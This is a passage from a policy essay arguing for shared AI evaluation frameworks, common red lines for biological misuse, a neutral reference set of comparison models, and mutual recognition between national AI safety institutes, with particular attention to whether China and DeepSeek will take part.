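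Shared tests look like the easiest place to start, because people on every side already ask for better testing. The July letter urges governments to invest in shared evaluation frameworks, AI Frontiers calls for research into how people are likely to modify open models, and Amodei wants testing to be mandatory. Companies that use the same test can still set different limits, but without a shared test they can't tell whether their limits differ.

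Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes lead the work, with specialists in fields such as biosecurity helping to define the threats. They cite two reports on biological misuse to show why the threats need defining. The US National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and similar materials, while RAND examined general language models. Both concluded that the AI of the time couldn't create a biological threat without considerable human expertise, but RAND's warning was much more urgent. Testers probably won't agree on a threshold until they agree which systems and attackers they are worried about.

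Common red lines would require more of both open and closed developers. Open developers would have to accept that a closed competitor may sell access to a model they couldn't publish. Closed developers would have to let outsiders attack their services and accept a lower limit if the safeguards failed. Biology may be the best place to start, since Amodei thinks even the Chinese government would have an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

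A neutral reference set would most help developers who rely on marginal risk. The body in charge would choose the comparison models, test them all with equal effort, and publish the date and reason for each change. It would also have to work fast. CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to assess Chinese models within 72 hours of release, but CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. Three days is probably too short for serious fine-tuning. An agency that assesses only one country's models for national security purposes would also not look neutral to the companies concerned.

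Mutual recognition would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every country. Özcan and colleagues see promise in the international network of safety institutes but note that its members have different priorities. Singapore's institute, for example, appeared to focus more on particular applications than on frontier models. Institutes could begin by accepting each other's measurements, while each government still decides what to allow.

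China's participation matters most, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. Amodei writes that testing would have to be global to be effective. Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026 left open the possibility of Chinese participation. Tech Policy Press notes that he encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, a Russian news article, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in the same month that even the company's most powerful models would be open. By December, DeepSeek had written down the conditions under which it would not release those models openly.
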